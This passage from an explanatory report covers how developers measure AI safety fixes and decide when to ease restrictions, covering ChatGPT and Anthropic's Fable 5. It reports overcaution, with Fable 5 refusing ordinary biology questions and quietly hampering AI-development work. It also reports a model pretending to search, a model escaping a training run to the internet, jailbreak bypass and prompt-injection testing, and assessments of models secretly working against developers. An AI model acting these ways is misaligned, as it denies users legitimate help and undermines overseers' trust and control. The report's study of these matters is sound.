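after: (0.0022 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.998 − 1) ≈ 0.025 per cent

The fix has therefore removed 60 per cent of the harm. However, this result depends heavily on the assumed specificity.

| Actual specificity | True prevalence before | True prevalence after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.78% | 0.038% | 0% | 100% |
| 99.80% | 0.063% | 0.025% | 60% |
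| 99.82% | 0.088% | 0.050% | 43% |
| 99.90% | 0.188% | 0.150% | 20% |

An error of 0.02 percentage points in the specificity can make the fix look perfect or less than half effective. To measure it even that precisely, people would have to check about 190,000 harmless conversations. The specificity may also change between the two periods, for instance because users start asking about different things. If it rose from 99.80 to 99.83 per cent, the true prevalence would be unchanged, and the fix would have achieved nothing.

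Reviewing only the flagged conversations takes much less work. In a million conversations from each period, the grader would flag 2,500 before the fix and 2,200 after it. Human reviewers would read these 4,700 conversations and confirm about 500 of the earlier flags and 200 of the later ones, again a fall of 60 per cent. Allowing for random variation, the fall would be between roughly 53 and 66 per cent.

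This shortcut assumes that the grader misses the same share of harmful conversations before and after the fix, but the fix can change that share. Suppose the retrained model still sometimes gives dangerous advice but words it more carefully, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 80 per cent to 40. The 200 confirmed cases would then represent about 500 real ones, compared with 625 before, so the fix would have removed only 20 per cent of the harm. Engineers can check for this by mixing known bad answers from both versions into the conversations the grader reviews.

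### Separating the fix from other causes

Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the fix. Suppose the medicines chatbot's dangerous advice falls from 200 cases a day to 80 in the week after a release. In the same week, newspapers report the fault, and conversations about medicines fall from 100,000 a day to 50,000. The rate of dangerous advice in those conversations has fallen only from 0.20 to 0.16 per cent. The fix probably removed about a fifth of the harm, and the news coverage accounts for the rest of the fall. Even this estimate would be wrong if the people who stopped asking differed from those who continued.

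A comparison of the weeks before and after a fix is also biased because developers tend to act when the numbers are unusually bad, and such numbers often improve even without a fix.

Misbehaviour rates can also change a lot while the model stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was adjusting system prompts and other settings during these periods, which may have caused some of the variation. A modest fall in misbehaviour after a release is therefore weak evidence that the release caused it.

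Comparing users who have the fix with a group who don't largely removes the effects of news and seasons, because these affect both groups. But users may change their behaviour once a fix blocks them. If the most persistent misusers leave the group with the fix, the remaining users were already less likely to cause harm, and the fix looks better than it is. Engineers should count harm per person originally assigned to each group, including those who left, and report how many left.

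Staggered start dates also cancel out the effect of news coverage that reaches every group at once. But if people know a restriction is coming, those in later groups may change their behaviour early. Some might rush to make requests that will soon be restricted, which would make the fix look more effective than it is.

Replaying old conversations keeps the users' messages the same, so news coverage can't affect the comparison. Engineers can also do this before release. Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often several OpenAI models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with live traffic. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were right about the direction 84 per cent of the time.

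The forecasts were less reliable about the size of a change. For GPT-5.4, they were on average no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. GPT-5.4 pretended to search while using its browser as a calculator 35.2 times per 100,000 answers, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one, and engineers may be able to remove those differences.

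### OpenAI's results on sensitive conversations

OpenAI faced many of these problems when it tried to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. After working with more than 170 clinicians, it updated the default model on 3 October 2025 to recognise distress better, avoid endorsing delusions and direct people to help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results. In the table, an "undesired" answer is one that did not fully meet the company's written standards.

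| | Psychosis, mania and related conditions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers, live traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Score on hard test conversations, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Score on hard test conversations, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
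| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The first two rows describe users, not ChatGPT's mistakes. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. At that scale, 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people a week, and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so the two figures can't be added together.

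These estimates are sensitive to grading errors. If only 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a grader with 99.99 per cent specificity would produce about as many false alarms as there are real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of these conversations, and that its estimates may change substantially.

The reductions in live traffic are the company's closest measure of how well the fix works, but it gives neither the underlying rates nor margins of error. A 65 per cent fall could mean that undesired answers went from 10 per cent of these conversations to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. These two improvements would have very different practical value.

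On the test conversations, the share of failures fell by about 89 per cent for mental health, 61 per cent for self-harm and 94 per cent for emotional reliance. In two of these categories, the fall was larger than in live traffic. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the tests are useful for checking whether old failures are gone but may miss new ones.

The clinicians' ratings can't be used to confirm the live-traffic reductions, because they compare the October model with GPT-4o, while the other figures compare it with the 15 August version of GPT-5. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. If each answer had one correct rating and the clinicians made independent errors at the same rate, each would have been right about 82 to 87 per cent of the time.

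Errors of this size make an improvement look smaller. Suppose the true share of bad answers fell from 40 per cent to 10, a reduction of 75 per cent. Clinicians who were right 85 per cent of the time would record a fall from 43 per cent to 22, a reduction of about 49 per cent. The real improvement over GPT-4o may therefore be larger than the clinicians' ratings suggest. But the clinicians may have disagreed in some cases because no single answer was right.

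It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI said that within a month it would start sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in late September that tests of this routing had begun (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI credits the self-harm reduction to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. It credits the other two reductions to the model update but does not describe a comparison group that would separate the update's effect from that of the routing.

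The evidence on side effects is limited. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October model scored better than the August one on most harmful subjects but slightly worse on extremism. On about 4,000 factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 per cent, a larger increase than chance would usually produce. It is unclear whether the mental health training caused this. Neither document reports how often the new model treated someone as being in crisis when they were not.

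Critics focused more on the scale of the problem than on the percentage reductions. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* pointed out that the small percentages represent millions of people. A New York Times investigation, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them needed hospital treatment and three died. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5 to 15 per cent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

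That range is consistent with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, since many people are prone to delusions without showing signs of psychosis to a chatbot in a given week. But it suggests that a validating chatbot could harm many more people than are in visible crisis. The Times cases also involve the outcomes that matter most, which OpenAI's grades for individual answers do not measure.

OpenAI's claim of improvement has some outside support. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that an MIT lab that had earlier studied heavy ChatGPT use with OpenAI found the newer model did significantly better in simulated crises. This supports the test results more than the live-traffic figures, which outsiders can't reproduce without OpenAI's data.

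### Later results for ChatGPT

The improvement only partly carried over to later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) came out on 12 November, less than six weeks after the October update. On the hard test conversations, GPT-5.1 Instant failed about twice as often as the October model on mental health (11.7 per cent against 5.6) and about four times as often on emotional reliance (5.5 per cent against 1.4). It still failed far less often than the August version.

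In OpenAI's live A/B tests, GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than the October model on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but neither difference was statistically reliable. GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test set but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. OpenAI explains that its test conversations are close to a worst case because they are typically very long and already contain bad answers from older models, whereas live tests also capture changes in how users behave.

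Williams and colleagues' results suggest that developers should not rely on hard test conversations to predict changes in live use. For subjects such as hate, violence and sexual content, OpenAI's hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of only 7 of 13 substantial changes, little better than chance, while replay correctly predicted 12.

Changes in the tests make progress harder to track. The August model scored 50.7 per cent on emotional reliance in OpenAI's October document and 68.8 per cent in its November one. Comparing the October score with a new model's November score would overstate the new model's improvement, because part of the difference would come from the change in the tests.

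OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described a fix for risks that emerge gradually. ChatGPT had started keeping short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs for a limited time, so that it could recognise a dangerous request whose meaning depended on a previous conversation. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 per cent across several conversations with the default model. It gave no starting scores, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. It checked for one side effect and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

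Live rates can worsen from one model to the next even when the developer is working on the problem. Williams and colleagues found that answers encouraging emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 Thinking to 32.1 with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Replay had predicted 10.6. The samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. Each new model therefore needs its own measurement. The rise does not show that the October fix failed, because OpenAI made that update to its default model, which is different from these reasoning models.

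OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) used an improved form of replay. Engineers ran old conversations through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so that faults in the replay system would affect both and largely cancel out. They forecast that unacceptable answers about mental health would fall by roughly 40 per cent, from about 0.03 to 0.02 per cent of answers, and that unacceptable sexual content would rise by 40 per cent. But OpenAI could not check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the replay system too much. Running the old and new measurements side by side for a month would have preserved the comparison.

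Test results and live results differed again the next month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that, in conversations with simulated users, the share of unacceptable answers about self-harm rose from 3.3 per cent with the previous default model to 9.9 per cent with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Live experiments showed no increase, and OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

How strong that live result is as evidence depends on how many conversations the experiments included. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 unacceptable self-harm answers per 100,000 with GPT-5.4 Thinking. At a similar rate, a group of 100,000 answers would contain about four unacceptable ones, and a tripling to 11 could still be due to chance. With a million answers in each group, a tripling would be obvious.

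The same assessment has to measure needless refusals. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

### Studying conversations without exposing them

All of these live measurements require a person or a system to examine private conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments. Software removed identifying details, AI models graded the conversations, and the researchers published only overall rates.

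These exclusions protect users but can bias the results. Someone who wants to talk about suicide may be more likely than other users to choose a temporary chat or refuse to share data. If the fix works less well for these people, the results will overstate how well it works. A developer could compare simple totals across all traffic, such as how often ChatGPT shows a crisis helpline, to see whether the excluded conversations differ.

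Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, gives analysts an overview of conversations without showing them individual ones. A language model writes a summary of each conversation that leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, because a description of a few people's conversations could reveal who they are.

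A system like this could show whether a fix had changed what people ask for, or whether conversations about medicines had moved to another product. It would be much less useful for counting rare faults. Before the fix, a random sample of a million of the medicines chatbot's conversations would contain only about 20 with the dangerous advice, and those might involve a dozen different medicines. The system could discard them as too few or include them in a large group about prescriptions. A separate grader would also have to judge whether the answers were correct, because a summary of a conversation's subject does not show whether the advice was right.

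Measuring harm that develops over several conversations is harder to reconcile with privacy, because the developer has to link one person's conversations over time, even if it removes their name. The developer can hold less private information by keeping only short notes for a limited period, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries, but then it can't regrade the original conversations when it discovers a new kind of fault.

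### Why a fix becomes less effective

A fix can become less effective even if nobody changes it. Suppose a fix removes 95 per cent of the harm in written conversations but only 50 per cent in spoken ones. If spoken conversations would account for a tenth of the harm without the fix, it removes about 90 per cent overall. If more people start speaking to the chatbot and that share rises to 40 per cent, the fix removes only 77 per cent. The developer should therefore measure each kind of use separately.

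Attackers also look for ways around a fix. Suppose a classifier blocks 99 per cent of attacks until someone finds a complete bypass, which takes 60 days on average, and the developer then needs 10 days to notice and repair it. The classifier is bypassed about 14 per cent of the time, so its average block rate is about 85 per cent. Raising its normal block rate to 99.9 per cent would increase the average by less than one percentage point, but halving the repair time would increase it to about 91 per cent. These figures assume every attacker learns of the bypass immediately.

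Developers have to repeat their attack tests after release. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It also promised to keep running automated attacks while the models were in use. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, applies a fix and tests again.

The repeated tests need both old and new attacks. Old attacks show whether a later change has reopened a known weakness, but a model can eventually resist nearly all of them. On OpenAI's test of known prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000 for attacks through connected services. A perfect score leaves no room to measure further progress and reveals little about untried attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model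 it had trained to discover new attacks.

### Checking a developer's figures from outside

Outside researchers can run attack tests on a public model, but they rarely have the private conversations needed to measure ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used public conversations instead. They took about 100,000 from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models write the final answers. For the three newest models, the resulting rates of misbehaviour were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. Errors were far larger for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which are largely missing from WildChat.

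That error is about as large as the improvements outsiders would want to check. A 65 per cent reduction leaves the rate at about a third of what it was, so a single estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three can't confirm it. Comparing two models on the same conversations should cancel some of the error, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would behave better only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. WildChat may also contain few of the most sensitive conversations, because its contributors knew their chats would become public.

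Outsiders would need more help from the developer to check a fix properly. The developer could keep the old version available to them for a few months and publish actual rates alongside percentage reductions. It could also let an independent team regrade a sample of flagged conversations under strict confidentiality. That team should choose the sample itself, because otherwise the developer could leave out conversations that would embarrass it.

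Developers can also register their predictions and methods before looking at the results. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, although they improved the replay system and revised the forecasts after the model's release. They made these changes before examining the live results. They later found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates into the registration as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made their method look better than it was. After correcting the error, they reported that the evidence no longer favoured replay over assuming that the old rates would continue.

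## Deciding when to widen, narrow or end a restriction

Writing down predictions before seeing the results makes it easier to act on those results. Suppose a new filter stops half of a chatbot's dangerous answers but refuses four times as many harmless questions as before. The engineers who built it may emphasize the first result, while the staff who handle complaints emphasize the second. They would have much less to argue about if they had agreed beforehand how many refusals of harmless questions were acceptable.

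In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular measures at each one, and be prepared to pause if those measures were not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar commitments by AI companies, including testing schedules and oversight arrangements. These commitments mainly concern adding safeguards as models become more capable, so a developer that may later want to ease a restriction also needs thresholds for doing so.

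### A rule written in advance

At each review, a developer can extend a restriction to more users, leave it unchanged, narrow it or reverse it. The rule should give a threshold and a minimum amount of evidence for each decision, along with a review date and the names of the people who decide.

In an invented example, the medicines chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day about medicines. An interim instruction in its system prompt has cut dangerous advice from 200 cases a day to 100, but it makes the chatbot refuse 500 harmless questions. The engineers add a filter that reads each draft answer before the user sees it. All users keep the instruction, and a random 20 per cent also get the filter. The developer adopts the following rule for a review after 14 days, with refusals counted per 100,000 conversations about medicines.

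| Decision | Fall in dangerous answers | Harmless questions refused | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the filter to everyone | 40% or more | 1,500 or fewer | 100,000 graded conversations per group, with the whole margin of error above 20% |
| Narrow the filter | 40% or more | 1,501 to 5,000 | The same, plus a replay in which the narrower filter still meets the 40% threshold |
| Hold for another 14 days | 10% to 40%, or too uncertain to tell | 5,000 or fewer | None |
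| Reverse (switch the filter off) | Less than 10% | Any number | 100,000 graded conversations per group |
| Reverse at once | Any result | More than 5,000 | One day's traffic |

The developer needs no evidence to hold, because holding is the default when the results are unclear. The rule should allow it only once, or the trial could continue indefinitely. Narrowing needs an extra test because it could let some of the harm return. Switching the filter off after a single bad day is less risky, since the interim instruction would still protect users.

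The head of safety could make the decision. The company's medical adviser, the support team and the engineers would each have two days to object in writing. An objection would delay extending or narrowing the restriction, but not an emergency switch-off, and a named executive would have a week to resolve it. The engineers who built the filter should present the results but not decide whether their own work succeeded. The developer may change a threshold after seeing the results, because the original rule may have overlooked something, but it should record its reason and what the original rule would have required.

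### A mixed result

After 14 days, the engineers grade 100,000 conversations from each group. They find 100 dangerous answers among users with only the instruction and 50 among users who also have the filter, a fall of 50 per cent with a margin of error from about 30 to 64 per cent. But refusals of harmless requests have risen from 500 to 2,000, so under the rule the developer should narrow the filter.

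The engineers can decide what to remove by grading the draft answers that the filter blocked.

| Subject | Extra harmless refusals | Dangerous answers stopped | Refusals for each dangerous answer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins and common painkillers | 900 | 2 | 450 |
| Other medicines | 600 | 48 | 12.5 |
| All medicines | 1,500 | 50 | 30 |

If the filter ignored questions about vitamins and common painkillers, refusals of harmless questions would fall to 1,100 and dangerous answers would rise only from 50 to 52. The narrower filter would meet both thresholds for extending it to everyone.

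With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be about six in a sample this size. Even at that rate, the filter would refuse about 150 harmless questions about vitamins and painkillers for each dangerous answer it stopped, over ten times as many as for other medicines. The engineers also chose these subjects after looking at the results, which makes it more likely that the pattern is due to chance. They should run the narrower filter on some of the 180,000 trial-group conversations they have not yet graded.

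### The biology restrictions on Fable 5

Anthropic started with a much broader restriction when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic says its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere. It expected the restriction to frustrate many legitimate users, but it thought the harm could be catastrophic.

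The block affected ordinary questions. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell*, a summary of tests by The Verge, reports that Fable 5 would not explain what causes hay fever, how asthma medicine works or how Ebola spreads, though it did answer "what is cancer" and "what is DNA". When Fable 5 declined, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually gave an accurate answer. Users therefore lost little, but blocking these questions also did little for security, since an attacker could get the same answers from Opus.

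Researchers objected as soon as the model came out, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. A day after the launch, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were too strict and said it was trying to block fewer harmless biology questions (The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

The biology block was still in place when Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the government's suspension. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* describes users posting screenshots of refusals and threatening to cancel their subscriptions. Derya Unutmaz, a doctor, gave up on the model after it refused to list ten unanswered questions in cancer research. A notice in Fable 5 described the safeguards to users as "intentionally broad right now". *Anthropic loosens Claude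 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) adds that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Meanwhile, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then wrote new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

Anthropic announced the new version on 7 August. Users had faced the original block for about 40 days, not counting the suspension. In the company's own tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent across its products, and far fewer questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology triggered one. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

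Anthropic's announcement does not give the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses or show whether that share rose, and neither can be worked out from the 85 per cent figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 received 100,000 biology requests a day, of which 50 were harmful, and the original classifier blocked 95,000, including all 50. If the new classifier blocked 14,250, fallbacks would fall by 85 per cent whether it caught 49 of the harmful requests or only 25. Anthropic could have published a limit on missed harmful requests and said whether the new classifier stayed within it, without revealing which subjects the classifier handles worst.

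### Disagreement about the danger

Some biologists think the block was unnecessary from the start. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, published during the June suspension, an anonymous biologist argued that nearly all technology can do both good and harm, so Anthropic should have to show that access to its models is unusually dangerous before restricting it, and that it had not done so. The biologist also argued that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, so even a very intelligent model can't speed it up as much as Anthropic supposes. The biologist added that if other companies copied the restrictions, people could lose help with health problems and undergraduate coursework, while Chinese models would offer the same abilities within a year.

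The argument about experiments is stronger for inventing a new drug than for copying a known weapon. Someone trying to grow a known pathogen doesn't have to search through billions of possible molecules, and a model that explained why their attempts kept failing could save them a lot of time. They would still need equipment, materials and some manual skill. Experiments are needed to measure how much a model helps such a person, and there is little public evidence on this.

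*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, shows how little evidence a risk judgement can rest on. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, but with different safeguards. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that it probably could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon. But they noted that this conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of a few people, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three experts had assessed the model's ability to help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its findings on chemical and biological weapons, although it had given other organisations a version of the model to test for other risks. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons of these kinds.

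Katie Moussouris and other security specialists objected to Fable 5's coding safeguards because attackers could use other models while defenders lost time. That objection is weaker for biology if Anthropic is right that attackers can't find the same help elsewhere. If the anonymous biologist is right about Chinese models, the objection will become stronger within a year. Anthropic should then review the biology block, even if its classifier has not improved.

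### Starting broad and narrowing later

A broad restriction makes most sense when one failure could be catastrophic and the developer has only a crude classifier. Anthropic's broad block let programmers and other users have Fable 5 while the company worked on a better classifier. A student whose question goes to Opus instead gets a slightly worse answer for a few weeks, which is much less serious than a successful biological attack that nobody could undo.

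But users may not wait for the developer to narrow the restriction. Some will leave, and others will disguise their questions or take them to another company's model. Complaints may then fall because the people most affected have gone, and the developer could mistake the drop for success. Threats to cancel are only weak evidence of how many people leave, so a developer should also compare how often biologists return with how often other users do.

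A broad restriction can last long after the reasons for it have gone. Whoever lifts it may be blamed for any later harm, while few people will notice that the system can now answer more questions. A review date helps only if someone has to justify keeping the restriction as well as easing it.

A block hides some of the evidence the developer needs to decide whether to change it. If Fable 5 never answers a question about viruses, Anthropic can read the question but can't tell whether the answer would have been dangerous. Users also learn not to ask about blocked subjects, so the questions that remain become less typical. A developer that starts with a narrow restriction gets this evidence sooner, but partly by letting harm happen, which may be acceptable for rude jokes but not for weapons.

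### Learning from small exemptions

Small, monitored exemptions can restore some of the missing evidence. Suppose a filter blocks 100,000 requests a day and scores half of them as low-risk. Each day, the developer lets through a random 1,000 of these 50,000, and reviewers read the answers. If none of the first 3,000 answers is harmful, the rate of harm is probably below 1 in 1,000, but unblocking the whole low-risk half could still produce up to 50 harmful answers a day. After 30 days without a harmful answer, that limit falls to about 5 a day. If the decision rule allows 5, the developer can stop blocking that half.

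This works only if a few failures would be tolerable, and for biological weapons, even one detailed answer could be too many. Users could also learn to write requests that get low scores. The developer could instead exempt people it has vetted, or have the model draft answers that only a few cleared reviewers see.

Anthropic had vetted users before Fable 5. Its 2025 report on safeguards says it let some users work without the weapons classifiers after manually checking their organisation, policy compliance and information security. It now exempts biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says researchers can apply.

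Vetted biologists' conversations can show which useful work the public block prevents and how often the model's answers contain something dangerous. They reveal little about how an attacker would behave, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details. A decision rule could require tightening the restriction again when the firms find either, before anyone has measured the harm.

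### How OpenAI eased ChatGPT's limits

OpenAI promised to ease restrictions on ChatGPT before it had published evidence that this was safe. On 14 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He wrote that OpenAI had since mitigated the serious mental health issues and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised a version with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, and erotica for verified adults in December.

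The model update meant to improve answers to people in distress was only 11 days old when Altman posted. OpenAI published the update's results 13 days later. They showed large improvements but could not show how vulnerable users would fare once the company relaxed its limits. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it presented as warmer than its predecessor. The new model did worse on the hard test conversations about emotional reliance, though not reliably worse in live use. It is unclear whether the warmer personality caused the worse test results.

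OpenAI did not release the adult content in December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said that month that the company wanted to improve its age prediction first. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. The company had announced a date before it met an obvious condition for the release, but it was willing to miss that date.

Anthropic was under pressure too, and *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) presented the new model as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. The main difference is that Anthropic eased its biology restriction by retraining the classifier for that purpose and left the riskiest subjects blocked. Both companies published only part of the relevant evidence. Anthropic reported the fall in blocked requests but not the harm it might now be missing, while OpenAI reported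 a fall in bad answers but not what would happen under looser limits.

Pressure from users can still lead to a better decision. At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden restriction that made it less helpful for developing advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that, after criticism, the company made the restriction visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". The users' objection was sound even without new measurements, because users can't report a false positive if they don't know that a restriction exists.

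User complaints are generally good evidence of the problems a restriction causes, but not of how much harm it prevents. OpenAI could have tested the looser limits on a small random group of adults, kept the stricter limits for everyone else, and set a maximum rate of bad answers in advance. The complaints would then have been a good reason to run the trial soon.

Competitors can also put pressure on a developer to loosen a restriction. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not increase. A rival's release may reduce the harm a restriction prevents, but the developer should test the rival's model before relying on that argument.

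### Safety reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides the progress of the company's most advanced models into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The table also draws on a longer account from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

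| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, including replays of employees' coding sessions |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks, a review of monitoring alerts, and outside tests for the most capable models |
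| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigations of suspicious accounts | No later stage |

OpenAI says it can't yet rely on a model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so it isolates models from the internet. Moving a model from research to internal use greatly increases the risk, even though the public still can't use it, because employees can give it access to company messages and source code.

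The reviews can stop training or delay a release. OpenAI says it has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But a decision rule must specify which results count as passing, as well as which tests to run. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, though it said it was still working towards full safety cases.

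OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. Under the company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The November post says that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so its involvement sounds optional. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so this process may change.

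A developer also has to decide who can reverse a rollout stage in an emergency. In September, a model reached the internet from an OpenAI training run. OpenAI's monitors quickly flagged it, but 日本時事新聞 reports that stopping the run took about two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, so most of the delay would come from deciding to use it.

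In late November, Scripps News reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, and that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. The 14-day wait gives staff time to find problems, but the company still needs to decide what evidence would make it wait longer.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has started to let some outsiders examine its evidence. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four can access unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each is assessing. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

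Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers say this is much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety employee whom OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects the assessments to become deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

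Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Its terms, as quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give it some protection against censorship. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

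These first assessments cover models during training and internal use. They could show whether OpenAI follows its own reviews at those stages, but they do not cover a decision to relax ChatGPT's limits for the public. To check such a decision, or Anthropic's biology change, outsiders would need the rule the company set beforehand, the rates of missed harm before and after the change, and enough private data to test both rates.

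## Telling users, customers and authorities

Outside assessors may take months to publish their findings, but people affected by a fault need to hear about it much sooner. Users, customers and authorities also need different information. Someone who has stopped taking a medicine because of the fault needs instructions, a business needs enough notice to adjust its software, and a regulator needs an account of what went wrong.

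### What each group needs

As soon as engineers confirm the fault in the medicines chatbot, the developer should contact people who received the dangerous advice, without waiting for the retrained model. It should refer them to a pharmacist or doctor. It shouldn't tell them to restart the medicine, because restarting some medicines at the full dose is also dangerous.

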